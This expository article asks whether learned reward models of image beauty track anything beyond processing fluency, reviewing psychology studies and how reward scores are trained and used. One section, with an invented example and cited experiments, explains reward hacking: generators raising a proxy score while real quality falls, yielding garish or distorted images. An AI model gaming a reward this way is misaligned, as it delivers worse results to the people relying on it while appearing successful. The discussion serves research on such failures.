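# Do learned reward models of beauty track anything beyond processing fluency?

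## Processing fluency and how a beauty score is learned

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, recognises or understands something. According to an influential theory in psychology, this ease feels good, and people take the good feeling for beauty in what they are looking at or listening to. A reward model is a neural network that gives an image, a recording or a text a score for how much people will like it. Developers train reward models on human ratings or choices and use the scores to build image and music generators, so the generators tend to produce whatever scores highly. If the theory is right, a network that copies human preferences will copy the preference for ease, but whether it also learns anything else is an open question.

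### The fluency theory

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, gave the theory its standard form. They define beauty as a pleasure that a person directs at an object and feels without reasoning about it. They distinguish beauty from aesthetic value because a work can have either without the other, as when a modern artwork has value but pleases no one.

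Their proposal has four assumptions. Objects differ in how fluently people can process them. Fluent processing is itself pleasant. People draw on that pleasure when they judge an object, unless they suspect that it came from something else. Finally, fluency has a particularly strong effect when it is unexpected and the person does not know its source.

Symmetry makes a thing easier to process because one half repeats the other, leaving less to take in. Strong contrast between a figure and its background speeds up recognition. People also process familiar things faster than new ones, and prototypical things, those close to the best or most usual example of a category, faster than unusual ones. People tend to like all of these qualities, and Reber and colleagues think this is because they all make processing easier. The overlap alone would be weak evidence for that, since perhaps people just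 like symmetry. Experiments that keep the object the same and change only how easy it is to see provide better evidence.

In one experiment, participants looked at slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by a contour that flashed by too quickly for them to notice. When the contour matched the picture, people recognised the picture faster and liked it more. Another experiment varied the contrast of circles and how long participants saw them, from 0.3 to 10 seconds. Higher contrast improved the ratings at short exposures but made no difference at ten seconds, when even a faint circle is easy to see. If people liked contrast for its own sake, it should have improved the ratings at ten seconds too. Ratings of dot patterns also follow ease of perception. People rate the same pattern as a "better" figure when its axis of symmetry is vertical than when it is horizontal, and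 rate it lowest when the axis is diagonal. They also detect vertical symmetry fastest and diagonal symmetry slowest, although the pattern contains the same information each time.

Reber and colleagues suggest that ease feels pleasant because it may be a sign that recognition is going well, without errors and with the right knowledge to hand, or that the thing is familiar and so unlikely to do any harm. There is reasonably direct evidence that a feeling is involved. Electrodes on the face picked up more activity in the smiling muscle when participants saw easy stimuli, within three seconds and before anyone had given a judgement. In a further study, the experimenters played background music. Ease no longer affected liking among participants who were told that the music might influence their feelings, but it still did among those who were told that the music might influence how easily things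 came to mind. This suggests that people judge by the pleasure that ease produces, and only indirectly by the ease itself.

One objection to the fluency theory is that people usually prefer a drawing to a single line, even though the line is easier to process. Defenders reply that people expect a very simple thing to be easy to process and can see why it is, so the ease gives them little pleasure. As complexity increases, the ease is more surprising and liking rises, until the thing becomes hard to process and liking falls. This is plausible, but it lets defenders use expectations to explain why people dislike an easy thing, so the theory is testable only if somebody measures ease separately, for instance by the speed of recognition. The theory also has rivals. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, point to a body of research that links liking to things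 that are hard to process.

### Simplicity, typicality and whose ease it is

A thing can be easy to process because it is simple or because it is typical, and it can be one without the other. A white disc on a black background contains so little information that a computer can compress it to almost nothing, but it is nothing like a typical photograph. A photograph of an ordinary kitchen is typical, so anyone who has seen kitchens will recognise it at a glance, even though it has hundreds of edges, textures and objects and compresses badly.

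Simplicity and typicality can each produce fluency, so evidence against one need not count against the other. If a reward model scores ornate, densely detailed portraits of average-looking people highest, its scores clearly don't track simplicity, though they may well track typicality. Reber and colleagues also warn against equating simplicity with ease. People often recognise a letter more easily inside a word than on its own, even though the word contains more.

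How easy an object is to process also depends on the person. Training in art or music makes complex works easier for people who have had it. In *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024) revise the theory and stress that ease can change with the task, even for the same person and object. In their example, androgynous faces were easy to process when participants only had to detect whether a face was present, and participants liked them. When participants had to sort faces into male and female, the same faces became hard to process, and participants disliked them.

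For a neural network, the nearest equivalent of ease is probability. Many networks, or calculations that researchers perform on them, assign each image a density, which is higher for images that are more probable under the model. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found that density mostly measures simplicity rather than typicality. They ranked small photographs by density under several kinds of network and compared the rankings with how well JPEG compresses each picture. For four of the networks, the rank correlations ran from 0.58 to 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. DINOv2, a network for extracting image features, was an exception, which they attributed to the tiny size of the pictures. They then retrained some of the networks on only the most complex tenth of the photographs, and in an extreme case on a single complex photograph. The retrained networks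 still gave simpler pictures higher densities.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models, the standard kind of image generator, assign the highest probability. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood, even though it makes the picture harder for a person to recognise, so a network's ease of processing can differ sharply from a person's.

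The most probable image is not a typical one. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed a hundred times. The most probable single sequence is a hundred heads, which is about eleven million times as probable as any particular sequence with sixty heads. But it will almost certainly never occur, because sequences with about sixty heads are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability. A blank image is like the run of a hundred heads. So a high probability under a model is at best a rough stand-in for typicality, and it tends to reflect simplicity instead.

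Ease of processing could therefore affect a beauty score in two ways. The people who supplied the ratings may have liked what was easy for them to process, or the network may itself be biased toward simple inputs. The second explanation is more speculative, because Lu and colleagues measured densities, not scores fitted to human judgements.

### From ratings to a score

Most image reward models start from a network already trained to turn pictures into useful vectors, or lists of numbers. A common choice is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two encoders, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Its training data were 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. At each step, the encoders process a batch of 32,768 pairs, and training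 adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own text's vector and away from those of the other texts in the batch. As a result, pictures that people would describe in similar words have similar vectors.

CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, without beauty ratings. The captions contain a good deal of information about subject and style, which helps in predicting those ratings. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which covers ratings of art, fashion and landscapes, CLIP's vectors predicted average aesthetic ratings better than those of networks trained only to name the objects in a picture. Because CLIP learns from captions, a beauty score based on its vectors can also draw on what a picture shows as well as on its lines and colours.

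To get a score from the vectors, a developer adds a small network called a head, which in the simplest case multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. People rate a set of images, say from 1 to 10, and the developer averages the ratings for each image. The developer then runs the images through the encoder and adjusts the head until its output for each image's vector is close to that image's average. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines a model with such a head, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which is built on top of CLIP. It is an aesthetic predictor, meaning that it scores the image alone, without the user's prompt. Averaging the ratings hides disagreement, since a picture that everybody rates 5 gets the same target as one that half the raters give 1 and the other half 9.

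Preference models are trained on choices between images instead of ratings. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where users typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked the one they preferred or declared a tie. They used more than half a million of these examples to train a preference model called PickScore. It encodes the prompt and the image as vectors with CLIP's text and image encoders, then scales the dot product of the two vectors to score the image for that prompt.

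A choice is not a number, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If images A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.2) about 3.32, and the probability of A is 7.39 / 10.71, or 69%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.2 would give the same 69%.

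Training starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them after each choice. When a user picks A, training raises A's score relative to B's in proportion to the probability the model had given to B being picked, here 0.31. When a user picks B, it lowers A's relative score in proportion to 0.69. If 69 out of 100 users pick A, these adjustments cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69). Training therefore settles on the score gap that reproduces the observed share of choices, without using any information about why people made them.

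On prompts not used in training, PickScore scored 70.5% for agreement with users' choices, on a measure that gives half a point when only the prediction or only the user's choice is a tie. Guessing scored 56.8%, as did an aesthetic predictor. Human experts, who had to guess what the users who wrote the prompts wanted, scored 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that, compared with plain CLIP, PickScore often favored the prettier image, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt.

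Such figures show that a score predicts people's choices, but not that it does so by the same process people use. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) makes this distinction between measuring aesthetic judgements and modelling the process behind them. A score might predict human liking well because it tracks the ease of processing that people respond to, something that usually accompanies that ease, or something else altogether.

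### Filtering, ranking and training

Developers use the finished scores in three main ways, one of which is to filter data. *LAION-5B* (2022), which presents a collection of billions of captioned images, describes a subset of 120 million "aesthetic" images selected with a linear estimator on top of CLIP. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained partly on a subset of this kind. The filtering removes low-scoring images before the generator trains on the subset.

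Another use is to rank outputs. The generator makes several images for a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried this by varying the starting noise and adding words such as "breathtaking" and "award-winning" to the prompt. Human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's ordinary output in 71.4% of comparisons, and to an aesthetic predictor's selection in 85.1%. Researchers also rank whole generators by the average score of their images.

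The use with the largest effect is training the generator itself. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Usually there is a brake, the KL penalty, which charges the generator for moving away from its starting distribution. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, give the standard objective, which is the same for music as for images:

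maximise (average score) − β × (distance from the starting generator),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how heavily it counts. The objective has an exact solution. The best generator makes each output with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score / β). With a large β little changes. As β shrinks toward zero, the generator ends up making only the output with the top score.

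### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that raters judge how good each of four images is, its merit, and unknowingly add a bonus of half a point for every point of ease. Their choices then follow the Bradley-Terry rule, with merit plus bonus as the score.

| Image | Merit | Ease | Merit plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.4 | 3 | 3.9 |
| C | 1.6 | 5 | 4.1 |
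| D | 0.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

On merit alone, raters would pick A over B 65% of the time, but with the bonus they pick B 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score B 0.4 higher than A, because that gap reproduces the 60% share. Given enough choices and a flexible enough network, the fitted scores will match the last column of the table up to a constant, so they will include the full bonus.

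The raters' bonus for ease can't be detected from their choices alone. Raters with no such bonus who sincerely judged the merits of the four images to be 3.5, 3.9, 4.1 and 0.5 would choose in the same way and produce the same reward model. More data of the same sort would not distinguish the two groups.

And yet the score is not a bad guide to merit. Across the four images it correlates with merit at 0.82, mainly because it recognises that D is poor. The trouble starts when somebody relies on it to find the best image. Ranking picks C, which has barely half the merit of A. A filter that keeps everything above 3.8 throws A out. For training, suppose that the generator starts by making all four images equally often. The exact solution above then gives these averages:

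| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Average score | Average merit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.85 | 2.18 |
| 0.2 | 4.03 | 1.86 |
| Close to 0 | 4.10 | 1.60 |

Gentle training improves the images by getting rid of D. Harder training keeps raising the score but lowers merit, until the generator makes only C and merit is lower than before training.

This is a small case of reward hacking, in which training raises a score by exploiting its errors, without improving what the score stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy for the true reward unhackable if raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. If the system can adopt any possible behaviour, a pair of rewards can meet this condition only when one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead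 defines hacking as occurring when a system trained on a proxy does worse by the true reward than the system it started from. The last row of the table meets that definition, but the row for a β of 0.2 does not. Work on image generators, such as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), uses a cruder test, which is whether scores rise while people find the images worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), attributes the frequency of hacking partly to the fact that the generator keeps changing during training while the reward model stays fixed, so training can eventually find whatever the reward model gets wrong.

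Real raters do something similar to the invented ones, at least with faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found that people tended to rank the more attractive of two real photographs as the better image, even when told to judge fidelity, and that preference models show the same bias. Attractiveness is not the same as ease of processing, but a preference for it would enter the score in the same way.

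Whether the bonus in the example was an error depends on what the score is for. If beauty is the pleasure that Reber and colleagues describe, then ease is part of beauty and the score should give credit for it. C would then be the most beautiful of the four images, even if not the one with the most merit, and there would be no hacking. So showing that a reward model's scores rise with ease proves little against it. A useful test has to check whether they also rise with anything else. In the example they do, because a point of merit adds twice as much to the score as a point of ease. If the raters had judged by ease alone, the score would have reflected only ease.

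### Four tests

Real images don't come with known values for merit and ease, so researchers have to infer what a score responds to. They can do this in four ways.

A prediction test starts with measures of ease, such as compressibility, symmetry, closeness to the average or how quickly people recognise the image. The researcher uses them to predict the scores of held-out images, then adds something else, such as the subject of the picture or expert judgements of its quality, and checks whether the prediction improves. If it does, the score tracks something those measures miss, though this could still be a kind of ease that nobody measured. If it does not, either the score tracks only ease or the researcher added the wrong thing.

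In an editing test, the researcher changes one property of an image, keeps the rest constant and measures the change in score. In the invented example, an edit that raised ease by one point at constant merit would raise the score by half a point. Such a result shows that the property itself affects the score, which a correlation across different images cannot show, though other properties may affect it too. It is also hard to change only one property. Sharpening a picture of a rotting carcass (an example from Reber and colleagues) makes it easier to see but also more disgusting.

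A conflict test compares items where the one that is easier to process is less valuable or less faithful to the user's request, as when somebody asks for an ugly or confusing picture. If the better or more faithful item scores higher despite being harder to process, the score tracks something beyond ease. If the easier item scores higher, ease outweighed value in that pair, but value may still count. In the example, B scores higher than A, but A would score higher than an image with a merit of 1 and an ease of 3. A single pair can mislead, so measuring the weight of ease and value takes many pairs with gaps of different sizes.

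The optimisation test is to train a generator to maximise the score and examine the pictures it produces. Plain, empty pictures would suggest that the score rewards simplicity. Rich pictures that all resemble one another would suggest that it rewards typicality rather than simplicity, and varied pictures that people admire would suggest that it tracks something more than either. The test is good at exposing preferences that are too faint to notice in ordinary images. But the result also depends on the generator, the training method and the strength of the KL penalty, and it may reflect mistakes in the score. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on HPS, a preference model, and got garish colours, duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. Duplicated limbs are neither simple nor typical, and hardly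 anyone finds them beautiful, which suggests that they result from mistakes in the score.

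## How well ease of processing predicts human ratings of beauty

A reward model that copied human taste perfectly would follow ease of processing as closely as people do. To tell whether a learned score depends too heavily on ease, we need to know how closely human ratings follow it. The experiments with flashed contours and faint circles can't show this because they varied only ease, whereas real pictures differ in many ways at once. Researchers therefore compute a measure of ease for hundreds or thousands of pictures and check how well it predicts people's ratings.

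### Measures of ease

The simplest measures of processing ease use only a picture's pixels. The software package *imagefluency* implements measures of contrast, symmetry, self-similarity and simplicity that Stefan Mayer and Jan Landwehr published in 2018. Contrast is the spread of light and dark values in a picture. The software measures symmetry by comparing the picture with its mirror image. A self-similar picture repeats the same pattern at different magnifications, as a fern does when each leaflet resembles the whole leaf. To measure simplicity, the software compresses the picture's file, which shortens it by exploiting repetition. The smaller the compressed file is relative to the original, the simpler the picture.

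Pixels leave out the viewer, though, and ease is supposed to depend on the viewer too. Dibot, Tieo and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty*, took their measure from VGG16, a neural network that learned to name the objects in photographs and that serves as a rough model of human vision. A picture passes through a series of layers. Early layers respond to lines and patches of colour, late ones to whole objects. For each layer, Dibot and colleagues computed sparsity, the degree to which a few units respond strongly while the rest stay near zero. Neuroscientists regard such a code as efficient. The formula is the Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality. With a layer's *n* activations in ascending order, from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

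G = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ).

A layer of four units with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4 has a G of 0.75, and a layer of four units with activations of 1 each has a G of 0. Other researchers use average activation as a proxy for the energy that processing uses. Average activation differs from G because it is 1 in both layers.

Nara and Kaiser (2024), in *Integrative processing in deep neural networks and human visual cortex*, measure what they call integration. They feed a network the whole picture, then two complementary halves of it, and average the activations for the halves. If the network processes the parts separately, this average will closely resemble the activation for the whole picture. The more the two differ, the more the network has combined the parts. Nara and Kaiser count integration as ease of processing because one efficient description of a whole scene is less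 demanding than many descriptions of its parts.

Compressibility measures simplicity, but it is less clear what the network measures capture. Dibot and colleagues point out that training tunes a network to the photographs in its training set, so pictures with similar statistics get sparser codes. Sparsity must therefore partly reflect typicality, and we can't tell from a correlation between sparsity and beauty whether people like simplicity or typicality.

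*Using Artificial Neural Networks to Understand Fluency in the Perception of Paintings* (Lin, Wagemans and Op de Beeck, 2025) tested whether these numbers match the ease that people feel. It used 343 Western paintings in nine styles, each rated for fluency by about 50 people. Integration in VGG16 correlated with the ratings at up to 0.6. The correlations were lower for simplicity (0.37), symmetry along the vertical axis (0.34) and the horizontal axis (0.26), self-similarity (0.13) and contrast (0.00).

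Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance, the proportion of the differences in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Simplicity accounts for about 14% of the differences in felt ease between these paintings, and integration for up to 36%. The integration figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of many combinations of network layer and way of dividing the picture. The zero for contrast is less surprising given that contrast also stopped affecting liking once people had ten seconds to look at a circle. Still, finding that symmetry or compressibility fails to predict beauty doesn't show much about ease.

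### What predicts the ratings

In several recent studies, people preferred the pictures that a network processed more easily. Nara and Kaiser found higher beauty ratings for scenes with more integration in the network across four studies with different pictures and tasks, and brain scans showed a similar pattern in the parts of the visual cortex that respond to scenes. When they altered the network's input pictures, neither basic properties such as colour nor the arrangement of the scene explained the link on its own.

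*Less is more* (2025) reports that the more people liked a picture, the less it tended to activate VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16. The study used 4,914 pictures of objects and scenes, which more than 1,000 people had rated online. According to the Science News article *Easy on the eyes is also easy on the brain*, the better-liked pictures also tended to involve less oxygen use in the brains of four people who had viewed them in a scanner, and this relation was stronger in the high-level visual areas than elsewhere.

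*Universal Beauty of Abstract Artwork Predicted by Artificial Neural Network Models* (Yu, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) controlled for complexity, style and shape size by using abstract ink-blob paintings by the artist LaoZhu in red, green and grey versions. The 617 raters agreed closely about which were beautiful, and the 422 Western raters, who were less familiar with the style, agreed about as closely as the 195 Eastern raters. The better-liked versions produced lower average activation in the middle layers of VGG16. A memory test with another 314 people gave little sign that raters simply preferred the more memorable paintings. Since complexity hardly varied, a preference for fewer elements can't explain the result. The conference abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

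Dibot and colleagues do report effect sizes, and their results are less clear-cut. One of their sets has 1,563 figurative paintings that 134 people rated for beauty. Another has 500 abstract paintings, but 100 Italian raters judged how negative or positive an emotion each one aroused, which is not quite the same as beauty. The table gives the share of variance that different predictors explained in paintings not used for fitting. "Features" are three numbers summarizing what each layer responded to.

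| Predictors | Figurative paintings | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity of a single layer (mean over layers) | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Sparsity of all 15 layers | 13.9% | 25.7% |
| Features of all layers | 2.9% | 46.4% |
| Features and sparsity of all layers | 14.2% | 47.6% |

In this prediction test, adding the features to sparsity barely increased the share of variation in beauty ratings explained for figurative paintings, but nearly doubled it for abstract ones. For the abstract paintings, adding sparsity to the features increased the share by only about one percentage point. The features may have added so little for figurative paintings because reducing a layer's activations, which can number over three million, to three numbers discards most of the information. Dibot and colleagues advise caution about the comparison for this reason.

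A more serious problem for the fluency theory is that sparser codes went with higher ratings in some layers but lower ratings in others. If people like ease, sparser codes should go with higher ratings in every layer. The calculation gives each layer its own weight, positive or negative, so the 13.9% includes effort that people apparently liked as well as ease. Dibot and colleagues suggest that ease may amplify whatever feeling a picture arouses, good or bad, or that pleasure may come from difficulty at one stage followed by ease at another. Sparsity in the early layers could also simply reflect texture and local colour contrast, which people could like or dislike for reasons unrelated to ease.

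In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020) looked for any features that predict liking, rather than focusing on ease of processing. Seven people in a laboratory each rated 1,001 paintings, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each, all on a four-point scale. The model is a weighted sum of a painting's features, with weights that can differ between viewers. A selection procedure kept thirteen features. Nine are low-level features that software can compute, such as contrast in hue, blurring and the size of the largest segment of the picture. People with experience of art judged the other four: whether the painting is concrete or abstract, dynamic or still, warm or cold, and positive or negative in emotion.

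The model predicted the ratings of all seven laboratory participants better than chance, even with weights fitted only to the online participants' ratings. It also predicted ratings within single genres, so it had not merely learned that people prefer Impressionism to Cubism. It still predicted the ratings without the four judged features, though somewhat less well. A model using only low-level features, with weights fitted to another 382 people's ratings of 716 photographs, also predicted how much people liked paintings.

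Some of these features may affect ratings through ease of processing. A concrete picture is usually easier to recognise than an abstract one, and concreteness was the main feature distinguishing the taste of 78% of the online raters, who tended to like scenery and Impressionism. But 15% strongly preferred abstract art and fields of colour, with a large negative weight on concreteness, and the remaining 7% preferred dynamic pictures such as Cubist ones. If concreteness works through ease, then ease lowers a painting's rating for about one rater in seven. A reward model fitted to average ratings would miss that minority's preference.

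Iigaya and colleagues also trained the last layers of VGG16 on the average ratings. Liking was easier to predict from the deeper layers of the network than from the early ones, although most of those deeper layers had learned only to recognise objects. This suggests that what a picture shows matters as well as how it looks. *Decoding Sensory Valuation in Complex Visual Images* compares the two more directly. For photographs, meaning had the strongest influence on pleasure, followed by measures of information processing. For paintings, information processing came first and meaning second. Plain visual statistics had the smallest influence on both, but it was still detectable. Human ratings therefore reflect something beyond these measures of ease, more so for photographs than for paintings.

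Viewers also partly agree about beauty in film. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (2026), low- and mid-level features predicted how viewers' sense of beauty rose and fell during the nature film *Home* and the painted animation *Loving Vincent*. A model fitted to some viewers also predicted the responses of others, but less well for *Loving Vincent*, perhaps because people interpret art in more varied ways than landscapes.

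### Empty pictures

Most collections of rated pictures contain hardly any ugly ones, because people upload photographs they are proud of. AVA, a standard collection of about 250,000 photographs from a competition website, has only 60 with an average rating between 0 and 1 on its ten-point scale. Without ugly pictures, the relation between a property and beauty may look weaker than it is, or may even appear reversed.

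Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetics without semantics*, tried to fill the gap. They started with a larger set of photographs and removed any with people, animals or man-made objects, so that raters would respond more to looks than to meaning, which left 5,684 pictures of natural scenery. Forty students then used sliders for contrast, colour, noise, blur and cropping to make some of the pictures as beautiful as possible and others as ugly as possible. Software applied the uglifying edits at random to further photographs. The final collection had 10,426 pictures, each rated 100 times by people online who did not know which pictures the students had edited. The table shows how some of the measures correlated with the ratings.

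| Measure | Whole collection | Unedited pictures only | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast at several scales | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Left-right symmetry | −0.34 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Up-down symmetry | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.01 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Perceived colourfulness | −0.03 | 0.36 | −0.01 |

More symmetrical pictures got lower ratings, the opposite of what fluency theory predicts. However, the symmetry scores came from a neural network that its developers had validated on album covers, and Parraga and colleagues have doubts about them. Among the highest-scoring pictures, they found low-contrast ones that had lost most of their features. The network scores an almost empty picture as symmetrical because its left and right sides are the same. The negative correlation may therefore have little to do with the symmetry people notice in a face or a façade.

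Raters called near-empty pictures ugly, even though these are about as simple as pictures can be. Such pictures should also produce little activation in a network like VGG19. If so, the relation between low activation and liking in *Less is more* can't hold at the lowest levels of activation. That study used pictures of recognisable objects and scenes, so it could easily have missed the point below which lower activation no longer goes with greater liking.

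But these results partly fit the idea that people find easily processed pictures beautiful. Contrast had the highest correlation with the ratings, and a faint picture is hard to make out however simple it is. In these photographs simplicity and clarity conflicted, and raters favored clarity. Scrambling the pieces of a picture also lowers its contrast measure, so part of what raters liked may have been a scene that holds together, which is close to what Nara and Kaiser mean by integration.

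The row for colourfulness gives reason for caution about the other studies. Among the unedited pictures, more colourful ones got higher ratings. But the students made pictures ugly both by draining the colour and by exaggerating it, and the correlation vanished when their edited pictures were included. A reward model fitted to a collection with few ugly pictures has the same gap in its training data.

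### Why people might like some difficulty

In the 1970s Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking for pictures follows an inverted U, rising with complexity up to a point and then falling. He argued that novel, complex and uncertain things increase arousal, and that moderate arousal is pleasant but too much is not. Redies, Bartho and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research*, summarise the later evidence as showing that people on average prefer intermediate complexity, but that preferences vary widely from person to person. The average curve may therefore fit rather few viewers.

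In *Beauty and structural complexity*, Lakhal, Darmon and colleagues (2019) tested the curve with random abstract images that ranged from smooth blobs to something like television static. They made two series of six images and asked people to choose between the two images in every pair within a series. About 350 colleagues, students and relatives took part unpaid, and about 700 other people were paid. The unpaid participants liked the fourth and fifth images best in both series.

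Compression alone does not explain the choices, because in one series the fifth and sixth images compressed almost equally badly, to 40% and 41% of their original size. The sixth was nearly pure noise. Lakhal and colleagues therefore replaced each small block of an image with black, white or grey, depending on how much black it contained, before compressing the result. This turns noise into an almost even grey but leaves larger shapes intact. The new measure, which they call structural complexity, was highest for the images people liked most. In these images, people may have wanted as much structure as possible and disliked noise, rather than wanting a moderate amount of structure. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned the block size and the threshold separately for each series of only six images.

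Graf and Landwehr's pleasure-interest model limits fluency theory to a viewer's first, automatic reaction, in which a picture that is easy to process gives pleasure. A viewer who then engages with the picture deliberately becomes interested if they come to understand something that was difficult at first, and bored if the picture offers nothing to work out. A single rating scale can therefore mix two kinds of liking, pleasure and interest. A person who clicks on the nicer of two images within a second or so is probably reporting something closer to pleasure.

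The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber treats the change in ease of processing as central. In his account, an observer constantly tries to compress what it perceives, and its reward is the number of bits it saves by learning to compress better. A blank image gives no reward because the observer can already describe it in a few bits, and static gives none because no amount of learning will shorten its description. The reward comes from patterns in between, which the observer has not yet mastered but can. The account therefore predicts an inverted U without appealing to arousal, and it also implies that interest fades once the observer has learned the pattern. It does not explain why people go on liking things they know well.

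Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value*, put ease and learning into one sum. The observer has a probabilistic model of the world, and the value of a stimulus is

value = *w*ᵣ × log *p*(stimulus | current model) + *w*ᵥ × (*V* after − *V* before),

plus a constant. The first term is present fluency, which is high when the observer's model makes the stimulus probable. *V* stands for how well the model fits the things the observer can expect to meet in future, measured as their average log-probability. The second term is therefore the expected gain from learning, and *w*ᵣ and *w*ᵥ are the weights of the two terms.

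An invented example shows how the sum behaves. Stimuli lie along a line, and the observer's model is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Future stimuli will have the same spread but centre on 2. Each stimulus moves the model's mean a tenth of the way towards itself. The weights *w*ᵣ and *w*ᵥ are 1 and 10, and fluency is measured relative to the most probable stimulus.

| Stimulus | Fluency term | Learning term | Value |
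|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.95 | 1.45 |
| 2 | −2.00 | 3.80 | 1.80 |
| 3 | −4.50 | 5.55 | 1.05 |
| 4 | −8.00 | 7.20 | −0.80 |

Starting from the easiest stimulus, at 0, value rises with unfamiliarity, peaks and then falls, as in Berlyne's curve. After long exposure to stimuli around 2, the model will be centred there and have almost nothing left to learn. Fluency then determines value, so the now familiar stimulus at 2 is still the favourite. Schmidhuber's account leaves out this effect of fluency. With *w*ᵥ at zero, the sum reduces to the fluency theory.

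Brielmann and Dayan report that a simple version of the model reproduces known effects of exposure, complexity and symmetry on ratings. This is encouraging, but the model's weights and its assumptions about the future can be adjusted to fit many results. A harder test is whether weights fitted to one set of ratings predict another. The model also implies a limit for reward models. A fixed score for a picture can reflect how much raters typically learned from it, but not how many similar pictures a particular viewer has just seen.

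### Expectations and goals

Yoo and two colleagues, including Piotr Winkielman, who helped write the original fluency theory, have since described its difficulties. They concede that people sometimes prefer pictures that are atypical, ambiguous or complicated, and that content matters enormously. In religious art, for example, people call angels and other noble figures beautiful but not devils, and they admire Picasso's *Guernica* partly for its message against war.

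They reply in part that ease depends on what the viewer expects. A snow shovel on a museum wall, as in a well-known work by Marcel Duchamp, is harder to take in than the same shovel in a garage. Ease can also be unexpected, as in the original theory. A Jackson Pollock painting looks impenetrable, so a viewer who finds it easy to take in is pleasantly surprised.

The other part concerns the viewer's goals. A picture that is quickly understood will please somebody who wants certainty but not somebody who wants to stay puzzled. Yoo and colleagues cite some evidence for this from an experiment by Hansen and Topolinski, in which people preferred atypical patterns to typical ones only after the experimenters had put them in an exploratory frame of mind. In a study of abstract art by Silvia and colleagues, the larger group of participants found paintings more interesting the more novel and complex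 they seemed, while a smaller group cared more about whether they could understand them. Viewers may also want a particular message. A communist, for example, may enjoy a skilful painting in praise of communism whether or not it is easy to process.

Adding goals to the theory, like adding expectations, makes it more believable but harder to refute, unless researchers induce or measure them beforehand, as Hansen and Topolinski did. Yoo and colleagues offer a testable prediction, that people will like ambiguous art when they only have to think about it and dislike it when they have to reach a conclusion, but they say nobody has tested it. They also admit that nobody had tested the original claim that people still enjoy symmetrical patterns and typical faces once they expect them to be easy to process.

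An aesthetic predictor receives the picture but no information about the viewer. If Yoo and colleagues are right, it can learn only the expectations and goals typical of its raters in the setting where they rated the pictures.

### The share of variance that ease explains

The most useful figure for beauty ratings of pictures other than faces is the 14% of variance that sparsity explained in the figurative paintings. The 26% for abstract paintings concerns emotion rather than beauty. Sparsity explained 25% and 28% in the two sets of face photographs that Dibot and colleagues also analysed. Pixel measures of simplicity have predicted beauty less well. In the collection of Parraga and colleagues, symmetry explained about 12% of the variance and complexity 3%, and in both cases the simpler pictures were rated less beautiful.

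That leaves most of the variance unexplained, but much of it is predictable. Dibot and colleagues mention other work in which networks trained directly on beauty scores explained up to 90% of the variance. A reward model can therefore predict human ratings far better than a measure of sparsity can. This doesn't establish whether the additional variance it explains reflects value, content or kinds of ease that nobody has measured.

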